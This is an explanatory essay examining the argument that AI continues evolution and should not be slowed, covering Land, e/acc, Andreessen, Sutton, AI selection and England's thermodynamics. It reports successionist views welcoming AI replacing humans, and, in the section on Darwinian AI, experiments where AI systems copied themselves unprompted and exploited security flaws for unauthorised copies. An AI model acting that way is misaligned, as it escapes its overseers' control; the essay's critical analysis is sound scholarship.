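# The view that AI is the next step of evolution and should not be slowed, and the replies to it

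## What the view says and where it came from

Accelerationism, in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), is the position that AI development should go as fast as possible, or at least that nobody should deliberately slow it. One argument for it, the evolutionary argument, is that AI continues the process that produced cells, animals and human minds, so its advance is inevitable or good, and people should not hinder it even if machines come to replace them. AI researchers, company founders and writers have defended all or part of this argument, and its oldest part dates from the 1860s.

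### Basic terms

The argument is mostly about AI more capable than people. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, explains that a chess program pursues one goal better than any human can, while a superintelligence would outdo people at virtually every goal.

The system's goals then matter a great deal. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its makers intend. This is hard because the makers have to express the goal somehow, and what they express can differ from what they intend. Suppose a company trains an assistant to earn high ratings from its users. The company wants helpful answers, but the training rewards anything that raises the ratings, and flattery may raise them more easily than help does. Pueyo lists the ways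 researchers have imagined a superintelligence turning out hostile: its makers specify the goals badly, the goals prove unstable, or (less often) some illicit group builds it.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that matter to their future. It could happen abruptly, or people could gradually hand over all their decisions. AI succession occurs when power over the future passes from humans to AI systems. Human extinction might accompany succession, but humans could also live on in comfort under AI systems, with very little say in events.

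### The argument in steps

Its defenders seldom set the argument out formally. Put together from its recurring parts, it runs like this:

1. AI continues evolution: it is the next stage of the process that produced life and then human intelligence.
2. Something stronger than human intention drives that process, either a tendency in physics or competition among firms, states and AI systems.
3. People therefore cannot stop it.
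4. The outcome is good, or at any rate no worse than continued human rule.
5. Delay is costly, because people die whom AI could have saved, or because a rival gets there first.
6. So nobody should slow AI.

A person can accept some of these premises without the others, and few people hold all of them. One can argue against slowing AI without mentioning evolution, on the grounds that the losses from delay outweigh the harms of haste, and many business arguments for speed take that form. Inevitability is weak support by itself. If nobody can stop AI, advising people not to stop it is pointless, unless failed attempts do harm.

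A person can also accept the early premises and reject the conclusion. Pueyo accepts much of the premise about competition, and imagines a world where engineers have solved the technical side of alignment and markets run with almost no political restraint. The firms that keep and reinvest the most earnings outgrow the rest, so the machines that run the economy end up serving the growth of firms, and not necessarily any human. Pueyo sees little reason to expect that the rich would escape the consequences, and recommends degrowth, meaning a smaller economy with more sharing and more democratic control.

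### From Butler to effective accelerationism

The English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. He wrote that machines are a new kind of life, which evolves much faster than animals do and reproduces with human help, so people are building their own successors. He predicted that humans would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. The piece is partly a joke, and unlike accelerationists, Butler ended by calling for an immediate war to the death against the machines.

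Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, also expected machines to succeed humans, but without a war. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which inherit its culture and knowledge instead of its genes. Parents expect their children to outlive and surpass them, and on this view humans can regard robots in the same way. Much of the later case for succession relies on that comparison, including the work of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who treats designed machines as a new stage of the universe.

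In the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land, then at the University of Warwick, identified capital rather than biology as the driving force. In the 1993 essay "Machinic Desire", quoted in The New World, Land described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence. The underlying idea is a feedback loop, which Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) explains by contrast with a thermostat. A thermostat keeps a room steady by correcting any drift from the set temperature. Land argues that commerce and industry instead stimulate each other, so that growth feeds more growth. The whole becomes more automatic as the loop tightens, and Land calls mankind "its temporary host, not its master."

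*The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence* (2014) is the transcript of remarks Land made at a conference that year. Its title comes from the single question that Land said had guided two decades of work. "Teleological identity" here means that capitalism and AI are heading for the same end point. Land's evidence was that researchers on intelligent machines and advocates of deregulated markets both keep returning to the vocabulary of spontaneous order and self-organisation. That is thin support for so large a thesis, since two fields can share a vocabulary without heading for the same end point. Land also put the convergence to the audience partly as a question.

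Land also does not make the usual claim that the outcome will be good for someone. He writes that the process is "inherently nihilistic" and grows in order to grow. The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) quotes the best-known line of "Meltdown", a talk Land gave in 1994: "Nothing human makes it out of the near future." The same article describes a party in San Francisco where the musician Grimes asked Land whether AI would simply eat the universe. Land predicted that AI would persuade her that this was more beautiful.

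In *The Artilect War* (2005), the researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that the disagreement would lead to a war late in this century that would kill billions. He divided humanity into Cosmists, who want to build godlike machines ("artilects", short for artificial intellects) whatever the risk to humans, and Terrans, who would fight to prevent it. De Garis sided with the Cosmists but was open about his misgivings. He stated more plainly than any other author in this history that a Cosmist accepts a risk of human extinction for the sake of something greater than humans.

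None of these writers called their view accelerationism at first. The academic Benjamin Noys applied the word to Land's ideas as a criticism, in 2008 according to The New Yorker, and popularised it in a 2010 book. The word has since gained other meanings. Left-wing accelerationists, including Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams in a 2013 manifesto, want to take over the technology that capitalism has produced, especially automation, and use it to move beyond capitalism. Neo-Nazis use the word for a plan to cause social collapse through terrorism, which is unrelated to the argument about AI.

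Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began in May 2022, when a Twitter account called Beff Jezos announced it. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts the announcement, which its author later admitted was something of a "shitpost". In December 2023, Forbes identified the person behind the account as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist and former Google quantum-computing engineer. The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism, which uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. Many effective altruists regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

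*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points on the Beff Jezos newsletter, comes close to stating the whole evolutionary argument:

- Evolution is a special case of a physical tendency that favours matter better at capturing and using energy.
- Intelligence is a faster adaptation of the same kind, and capitalism is itself a form of intelligence (a thought the *Notes* trace to Land).
- Higher intelligence finds resources more effectively, so the odds favour it.
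- Regulators cannot model a system as complex as civilisation. Competition among many experiments will therefore do better than control from above.
- Had every ancestral species feared the new branches growing from it, human civilisation would never have appeared.

On this view, the movement's task is to help the process along. It has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it does not matter whether minds run on silicon or neurons. The *Notes* were, by their own description, quickly put together, and they assert most of their steps without deriving them. They are good evidence of what the founders believed in 2022, but weaker evidence of what their followers believe. The New Atlantis found many of e/acc's sympathisers outside AI, among technologists tired of public suspicion of their industry.

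One such sympathiser was Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the early browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" appeared in October 2023, seven months after an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause their most powerful work for at least six months. The manifesto's central image is "the techno-capital machine of markets and innovation" (Fortune, 2023), which spirals upward without end. This resembles Land's runaway loop, and the manifesto lists Land among its patron saints. But Andreessen expects the machine to make people rich, whereas Land's loop does not run for anyone's benefit.

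### Wanting speed, accepting succession, welcoming it

Three positions sit under the one label, and critics and supporters alike tend to run them together.

Some people want AI to advance quickly so that it can benefit humans. They think of AI as a tool that will cure diseases and raise incomes, and they expect humans to stay in charge of it. If they came to believe that AI would take power from people, their concern for human benefit would give them a reason to slow down.

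Others accept AI succession. They expect machines to take over sooner or later, and they think resistance is futile or see no strong reason to prefer human rule. A person can hold this view with regret, as they might accept that their country will decline.

Still others welcome succession, because they think the machines would be worth more than humans are or would carry intelligence further. De Garis's Cosmists hold this view. By most accounts, Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, also took it in a quarrel with Elon Musk over whether favouring humans is a prejudice. Successionism usually means the view that AI succession would be good, or at least that people should not resist it, so the term covers those who welcome succession and many who merely accept it.

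Proof that a superintelligence would escape human control ought to change the mind of someone who wants AI developed quickly for human benefit, but it would not much trouble a Cosmist, who would ask instead what the machines would be like.

E/acc does not fit into any one of these groups. The *Notes* say that parts of the movement, including Beff Jezos, are "post-humanists" who think consciousness must move to non-biological hardware to reach the stars. This position welcomes a successor to biological humans, or nearly does. But The New Atlantis reports that Beff Jezos and a second founder, known as Bayeslord, have repeatedly said they support efforts to align AI with human welfare. Bayeslord called such work valuable "reliability engineering" and objected only to letting fear lead. The label "e/acc" therefore doesn't show whether someone wants humans to remain in charge.

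### Andreessen as a test case

Andreessen is among the most prominent people to argue for building AI at full speed, but he rejects the first premise. In June 2023, four months before the manifesto, he published the essay "Why AI Will Save the World". In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, he writes that AI is mathematics and code, "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people," and not a living being that evolution has prepared over billions of years for a struggle to survive. He argues that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that it is no more likely than a toaster to decide to kill someone. He calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", a phrase that AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) also quotes.

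Andreessen does not see AI as humanity's successor, since he describes it in the rest of the passage as something people own and control. His denial that AI is a product of biological evolution with an animal's drives does not by itself rule out that view. Someone could agree with him and still hold, as Moravec does, that unliving machines carry on what evolution began.

Andreessen argues for speed on other grounds. In the June essay, he promises a tutor for every child, an AI collaborator for every scientist, and faster productivity growth. He says the single greatest risk is that China, and not the United States and its allies, wins dominance in AI. In the manifesto, he makes the most extreme form of the argument against delay. He writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and 404 Media quotes the next sentence, in which he calls deaths that a prevented AI could have prevented "a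 form of murder". These arguments all belong to the fifth premise. The manifesto's evolutionary language describes the market. The Free Market Futurist quotes Andreessen calling the market economy "an exploratory, evolutionary, adaptive system", and on this view AI is one of the things the market produces.

Two steps in Andreessen's argument are still open to question. Something can have goals in the sense that matters for alignment without being alive, as Pueyo's chess program does when it pursues a win. And if the market is an evolutionary system, AI products do face a kind of selection, over months and years instead of billions of years.

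Andreessen and the *Notes* therefore both advise building AI quickly, but their reasons cannot both be right. Andreessen thinks this is safe because AI is not a new form of life and has no stake in its own survival. The *Notes* argue that AI should be built quickly because it is the next form that life and intelligence will take. An accelerationist who calms people's fears by saying that AI is not alive cannot consistently appeal to evolution to explain why it should inherit the Earth.

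## Whether technology and AI continue biological evolution

Andreessen and the *Notes* disagree about whether AI continues evolution, partly because the claim has two meanings. It can mean that AI comes next in a long series of stages or, more exactly, that the mechanism that shaped living things now shapes AI too.

### Stages, versions of life and major transitions

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning (training a machine through trial, error and reward), calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" in *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he describes the stages more fully. He says that dust came first and formed stars, stars made planets, life arose on a planet, and living things are now making designed entities.

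Sutton's last step depends on a contrast between replication and design. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which make copies of themselves without understanding what they copy. Parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. According to Sutton, a designer understands what it makes, and so can change it faster and in more ways. He expects AIs to eventually design other AIs, and thinks replication may disappear altogether.

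The physicist Max Tegmark, in the book *Life 3.0* (2017), sorts living things by how much of themselves they can redesign. A bacterium is Life 1.0. Evolution fixes both its body ("hardware") and its behaviour ("software"), so new behaviour develops only over generations. Humans are Life 2.0. They keep roughly the body that evolution gave them, but can change their software by learning a language or a trade. Life 3.0 would redesign its hardware as well. The categories depend on ability rather than ancestry, so a machine could count as Life 3.0 without descending from earlier life. Tegmark does not draw the accelerationist conclusion that AI should not be slowed. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems in a 2023 open letter.

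In 1995, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry introduced the idea of major transitions in evolution, such as the joining of separate genes into chromosomes and of single cells into animals and plants. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) explains that they defined a transition mainly as a change in how living things store and transmit information. They added that units which once replicated alone can afterwards replicate only as parts of something larger. Later biologists made this second feature the test, so only the appearance of a new population of evolutionary individuals now counts as a transition, however important other innovations may be. The paper notes that human language, the eighth item on the original list, fails this stricter test because speakers did not fuse into a larger organism.

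One can fairly argue that AI is a transition under the older definition. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* describes transitions as changes in inheritance and organisation that alter what later lineages can evolve, and computers have certainly changed how people store and pass on knowledge. *Cognition spaces* (2026) applies similar reasoning to memes, which are words, norms and other pieces of culture that spread by copying. Memes depended on human minds and institutions until recently, but language models can now copy and recombine them easily outside any brain. In this account, though, the memes evolve, and the model is a new medium for them.

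The stricter test is much harder to pass. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have suggested that humans and AI could one day form a single evolutionary individual, as two microbes once merged into the complex cell, though the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* calls the idea speculative. According to Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, either AI systems would have to form reproducing lineages of their own and enter a partnership with humans, or people would have to pass AI on to their children as part of normal human development. Neither is true of today's systems, and in both cases the human and the AI would have to reproduce as a unit.

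Past transitions are also poor precedents for replacing humans, because the new individual consisted of the earlier ones. Genes survived inside chromosomes, and the ancestral microbes survived inside the cell, though they lost much of their independence, which may itself be bad.

Szathmáry, one of the two founders of the framework, now thinks a further transition may be close and regards it as a danger. In *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry discuss AI systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They believe current trends may soon produce such systems, and they want governments to act before that happens. Szathmáry thus accepts much of the continuity premise but draws nearly the opposite conclusion from e/acc.

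### AI models and the three conditions for natural selection

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin stated the conditions for evolution by natural selection without mentioning genes. The members of a population must vary, offspring must tend to inherit the variations, and some variants must leave more offspring than others because of how they differ. Any population that meets these conditions will evolve, whatever its members are made of. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says that AI meets them, since many developers build systems with different features and competition determines which features become common.

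AI models easily meet Lewontin's condition of variation. They differ in size, training data and design, and even two training runs of the same design produce slightly different networks. Engineers usually introduce changes because they expect an improvement, whereas genetic mutations arise regardless of what an organism needs. This difference does not disqualify AI, because Lewontin's conditions do not require variation to be blind.

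Inheritance depends on how a developer makes the new model:

- **Fine-tuned copies.** A developer takes the weights of an existing model (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour) and trains them a little further, perhaps on medical texts. The new model starts with every weight of the old one. This is close to a bacterium dividing.
- **Distilled models.** A "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model. Each student got its starting weights from one family and its habits of reasoning from another. Bacteria do something comparable when they take up genes from unrelated strains, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* suggests that a future AI might likewise find and absorb the code it needs to survive.
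- **Successive versions.** A company may train its next model from random weights. The old model then passes on no weights at all. What carries over is the data, the training code and the engineers' memory of what worked, so inheritance runs through the company.

Rainey says today's large language models show "persistence without descent". Their makers retrain and update them and keep the improvements, which resembles Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. Rainey calls this kind of change non-Darwinian. That description is persuasive for a company's main product, but it fits the thousands of fine-tuned copies of open models less well, because each of those descends from an earlier model.

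Some theorists would drop the requirement of descent. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can undergo Darwinian evolution even if its members never reproduce, so long as their interactions with the environment change which variants remain. A persistent AI system could be under selection by that definition. The definition is useful for research on the origin of life, before reproduction had begun, but it makes it too easy to count a process as a continuation of evolution. Hard pebbles outlast soft ones on a beach, for example, but few people would call that a continuation of biological evolution.

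Some models also leave more copies than others. A company runs more copies of a popular model and retires an unpopular one, and developers make more derivatives of an open model that works well. But people decide on almost all of this copying. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* recounts a meeting at which Joshua Lederberg and the AI research founders Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve into humans' successors. It gives the reply that this cannot happen until computers replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it.

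Natural selection doesn't require a thing to copy itself without help. Viruses evolve although they need a host's cells to copy them. Samuel Butler made the same point in *Erewhon* (1872), where he observed that nobody says red clover has no reproductive system just because it needs the bumblebee. The better objection is about who does the selecting, since an AI company plans its next model, whereas a bee doesn't plan the next generation of clover.

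The philosopher Maarten Boudry develops this objection in the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He and Simon Friederich hold that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that it becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent agents. They think AI meets the minimal definition of natural selection but is being domesticated, like a breed of dog. Breeders can select for docility, so selection need not produce the selfish AIs that Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), expects from competition.

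Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw much the same line, between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. They and Boudry disagree over how near the ecosystem scenarios are, and Boudry thinks they overstate the danger. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They concede that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that it would let evolution begin outside human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators still have no reproducible way to tell when a system is evolvable enough to need such controls.

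As of late 2026, AI models undergo a kind of selection, but it is much closer to plant breeding than to natural selection.

### Design in place of replication

Sutton's contrast is a problem for anyone who argues that AI continues evolution by the same mechanism. Natural selection requires variants that leave more or fewer copies. If AIs come to design their successors from scratch, competition might still remove bad designs, as it removes bad cars from the market, but there would be no heredity in the biological sense. AI would then continue evolution only in the sense that it comes after it.

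Each of the earlier stages in Sutton's series also supplies the material or setting for the next, and then a different process takes over. Stars do not inherit traits from dust, and planets do not compete to leave offspring. The history of the universe can reasonably be described this way, but the description does not imply that the fitter kind will win or that the next stage will preserve anything from the last. Those inferences need a mechanism common to all the stages.

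By Sutton's own definition, it is also doubtful that present AI belongs to the age of design. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the billions of weights, and researchers can explain only a small part of what those weights do. They can still copy the finished model perfectly. Sutton says replicators do the same thing, making copies without understanding them. His best-known essay, "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), adds to the tension by arguing that methods relying on computation and learning have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. People would design even less of the AI Sutton hopes for than they do of today's. He could answer that researchers will understand the principles of learning without understanding everything a system learns, and he does expect them to work out eventually how intelligence works. But the transition he describes as under way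 depends on that forecast.

### How far AI now designs AI

AI's part in building AI has grown quickly, and the most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic counted only the lines merged to production that its records could attribute to Claude. Those records have gaps, and automatic generators wrote some of the other lines. But lines of code are a poor measure of how much design work Claude does. Anthropic also found that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which it says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

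Anthropic published a more relevant estimate in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and grouped them under 542 headings at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then graded the work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone).

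Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. None of the measured work reached AL5. The obvious weakness is that Claude graded itself, using records that Anthropic selected.

To examine AI's effect on the speed of AI development, METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's performance data, computing power and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment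 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the doubling is right, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to around ten because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She calls the number very uncertain, and it depends heavily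 on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally.

Choosing what to work on remains mostly a human job. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asked Claude models for the next step, without showing them what happened afterwards. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. This sample favors the models, because Anthropic selected moments when the human had made a mistake. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

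In a separate experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

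CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. If the figures are accurate, Sutton's fourth stage is better supported than it was a year earlier, since AIs now do much of the work of making AIs. That work is still not natural selection, because Anthropic's staff set the aims and decide which model comes next, and a laboratory run wholly by AIs would also choose among designs on purpose.

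### Whether evolution was heading anywhere

Natural selection has no goal, though calling AI the "next step" suggests that evolution has a direction. Selection favours whatever leaves more copies under current conditions, which is sometimes a simpler body. Tapeworms, for example, have no gut, although their ancestors did.

In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould offered the best-known explanation of why evolution nevertheless looks like progress. Life began about as simple as it can be. Gould called this minimum the left wall because it marks the left edge of a graph of complexity. Lineages that start there and change at random can only spread towards greater complexity.

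A small calculation shows how strong the illusion can be. Suppose 10,000 lineages start at the wall and each takes 100 steps, with equal chances of going up or down in complexity. A lineage at the wall stays there if its next step would be down. At the end, the average lineage is about 7.5 steps above the wall and the most complex is about 40 steps above it, even though nothing favoured complexity. The most common position is still at the wall. Gould thought the history of life followed this pattern, with bacteria dominant throughout and complex animals forming a thin tail at the high end of the distribution.

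Richard Dawkins replied in a 1997 review that Gould had chosen the wrong measure. Predators and prey keep improving in response to each other, and over long periods such arms races build eyes, wings and nervous systems far too intricate for a random walk to produce. On this view there is real progress within lineages, even if most life remains bacterial. The growth of information processing is a plausible example of such progress. Nervous systems let animals respond to events within a lifetime, and language let people pass on what they had learned.

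Gould's model does not rule out such trends, but the fossil record shows that they depend heavily on circumstances. Ornella Bertrand and colleagues found in 2022 that mammals' brains became smaller relative to their bodies after the extinction of the dinosaurs, because their bodies grew faster. Relative brain size increased only later, separately in several lineages, probably as competition increased. Larger brains were therefore an advantage in some lineages, but this does not show that life in general tends to become more intelligent.

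Gould made an exception for human culture. He accepted that technology does advance, because people can pass on what they learn and borrow from any other tradition, while separate species mostly cannot merge again. He therefore disliked the phrase "cultural evolution", which he thought obscured how differently culture and species change. If Gould is right, AI is improving rapidly because people keep and share inventions, not because it continues a trend that began with bacteria.

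## The argument from thermodynamics

Guillaume Verdon thinks that thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, pushes life towards complexity, whereas Gould thought that nothing in particular did. The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argue that matter with a supply of energy rearranges itself to capture more, and that this tendency explains evolution, intelligence and capitalism. On this account, life replicates because many copies of an organism consume more energy than one, and civilisation should expand beyond the solar system because most of the available energy is there.

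Verdon concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy, and that this bias leads towards larger and smarter civilisations. He also takes the separate step of treating the bias, the "will of the universe", as a guide to conduct. For the physics he relies on the work of Jeremy England. England's equations are mostly about molecules, so the argument depends on how far they apply beyond them.

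### Entropy, free energy and the second law

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a thing look the same from outside. A drop of ink in a glass of water has lower entropy than evenly tinted water, because fewer arrangements of the molecules keep the ink together. The second law of thermodynamics says that the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall, apart from tiny, brief fluctuations. One part of the system can still become more ordered if the rest becomes disordered by at least as much. This happens when a plant grows, and when a refrigerator cools milk while warming the kitchen.

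Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work at a given temperature. Petrol has plenty of it. Once a car has burned the petrol and the heat has spread through the air, the energy still exists but can no longer do work. Physicists say that the car has dissipated the free energy.

The second law determines which way a process can go, but not how fast. At room temperature and ordinary pressure, a diamond has more free energy than the same carbon as graphite, so the law allows diamonds to turn into graphite. Even so, diamonds can last for billions of years.

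### The minimum cost of a copy

England starts from a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. It compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards, like a film in reverse:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(Q / kT)

Q is the heat that the forward process releases into its surroundings, T is their temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If a molecule releases 10 kT of heat as it changes shape, the forward path is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as its reversal. The relation holds even when an outside force is pushing the system, provided that the force is applied in reverse order on the reversed path.

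England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied this to things that copy themselves. Suppose a replicator makes copies at a rate g, and a new copy falls back into exactly the materials it came from at a rate δ. The ratio g/δ then measures how irreversible the copying is, and irreversibility has a minimum cost in entropy:

Q / kT + Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here Q is the average heat released in making one copy, and Δs is the change in the internal entropy of the replicator and its ingredients, in units of k. Faster copying and greater durability both raise the minimum.

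England's simplest example is a strand of RNA that copies itself in a test tube and doubles in number every hour. He had no measurement of how long exact reversal of the copying takes, so he used the time water takes to cut such a strand, a half-life of about four years, and assumed that exact reversal is slower still. He also took the change in internal entropy to be negligible. Four years is about 35,000 hours, and the natural logarithm of 35,000 is about 10.5. Multiplying this by the thermal energy at ordinary temperatures, roughly 0.6 kilocalories per mole, gives a minimum heat release of a little over 6 kilocalories per mole, though England's figure is 7. The reaction releases about 10, so the molecule operates fairly close to the limit.

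DNA survives in water far longer, with a half-life of about 30 million years. A DNA version of the same reaction would have to release at least 16 kilocalories per mole, more than the reaction can supply, so DNA could not copy itself that fast by this method. Cells copy DNA much faster, but they use enzymes that consume extra fuel.

These numbers are the minimum energy needed for fast copying. They don't show that any copying will happen, just as the minimum fuel needed for a flight to Sydney doesn't show that anyone will go.

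England comes closest to Verdon's claim when he remarks that, other things equal, a replicator that releases more heat has the potential to grow faster. But the heat only limits how fast a replicator can grow, and its actual growth can be much slower. England estimates that the bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than six times the minimum heat when it divides. He adds that thermodynamics alone might let it grow far faster on the same heat. Its growth is more likely to be limited by chemistry, such as the speed at which the cell can build proteins.

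Under the formula, a replicator can also lower the minimum energy it needs to copy itself by being simpler or wearing out sooner. England suggests that RNA's fragility could have been an advantage over DNA in the right circumstances. This is a problem for anyone who argues that the same physics favours ever more elaborate civilisations.

Even the RNA example is now disputed. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, points out that water cutting a strand is a different reaction from copying in reverse, which has to reabsorb a by-product called pyrophosphate. In experiments with enough pyrophosphate in the solution, reversal has taken as little as a minute per unit of the strand, so England's assumption that reversal is slower than water damage can fail.

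England's population model requires a replicator to multiply and to revert to its original ingredients, both at fixed rates per individual, and Kolchinsky also shows that no replicator can do this. Real organisms do die at fixed rates, but they turn into waste, and the speed of that process has no general connection with the entropy that copying produces. If one puts the observed death rate of *E. coli* into the formula, the inequality holds but is useless, because the bacterium produces more than 40 billion times the minimum entropy the formula gives. Kolchinsky uses the same theoretical framework as England and objects only to how England applies it here. If he is right, the 2013 result does not establish a general link between the heat a replicator releases and its growth.

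### Dissipative adaptation

The *Notes* rely more on England's later hypothesis, dissipative adaptation. According to this hypothesis, matter driven by an outside source of energy, such as light, shaking or a voltage, tends to settle into forms that absorbed and dissipated energy well while they were taking shape.

To change shape, a clump of molecules usually has to get over an energy barrier. An external energy source, or drive, can supply the energy. If the clump then loses that energy as heat, it no longer has enough to change back, so the change lasts. Over time the clump accumulates changes that happened while it was absorbing energy well. It can look adapted to the drive, although nothing has copied itself and natural selection has played no part.

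*Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014) illustrates this with a particle that can sit in one of three positions in a row. It starts in the middle, with equal barriers on both sides. An outside force then makes the left-hand position and its barrier rise and fall together. Jumps to the left usually happen when that barrier is low. The left-hand position is also low then, so the particle releases heat as it lands. The barrier to returning to the middle is equally high from either end. If that height is 10 kT, the paper's formula gives about 27 times as many jumps to the left as to the right, averaged over a full cycle of the force.

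For larger systems, the paper compares two possible outcomes from the same starting point. Other things equal, an outcome is more likely if:

- it includes more microscopic arrangements;
- the system can reach it quickly, without crossing many high barriers;
- the paths to it release more heat on average;
- the amount of heat varies little from one path to another.

Only the last two concern dissipation, and they can have opposite effects, because paths that release a lot of heat on average may also vary a lot in how much they release. Perunov and colleagues say that the likely outcome is not simply the one with the highest average dissipation. A driven system can also use much of its energy repeating the same cycle of states, which releases heat without producing any lasting change.

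To get from this equation to a general tendency, England must also assume that, among the vast number of arrangements open to a large system, many are about equally easy to reach, so that dissipation can determine which one the system ends up in. In *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*, England (2015) calls this a speculative hypothesis that researchers must test in particular systems. He also warns that a history of absorbing energy need not leave something that still absorbs it. A singer's note can make a wine glass vibrate until it breaks, and the result may be "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet." Dissipation therefore need not increase over time, and close to equilibrium, a system under a steady drive settles into the state that produces the least entropy.

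### From driven matter to civilisations

Verdon says that his exponential preference comes from Crooks's theorem and a related one by Christopher Jarzynski. But the exponential in the Crooks relation compares a process with its own reversal, not one future with another. Burning a sheet of paper releases a great deal of heat, so the ash will never turn back into paper. The sheet may still lie in a drawer for three centuries if nothing sets it alight. To know which future is more likely, one also has to know the barriers, which for a civilisation include laws, wars, the supply of chips and people's decisions.

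Intelligence does not appear in the derivation. A forest fire dissipates energy quickly, while a library dissipates hardly any. More intelligence can increase dissipation, as when people learn to drill for oil, or reduce it, as when an engineer designs a chip that does the same calculation on half the power. (People may then run more calculations, but that would be an effect of demand.) The *Notes* also say that nobody need worry about intelligent machines without consciousness, because such "zombie" minds would be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage. England's equations have no term for consciousness either, and the *Notes* give no other derivation.

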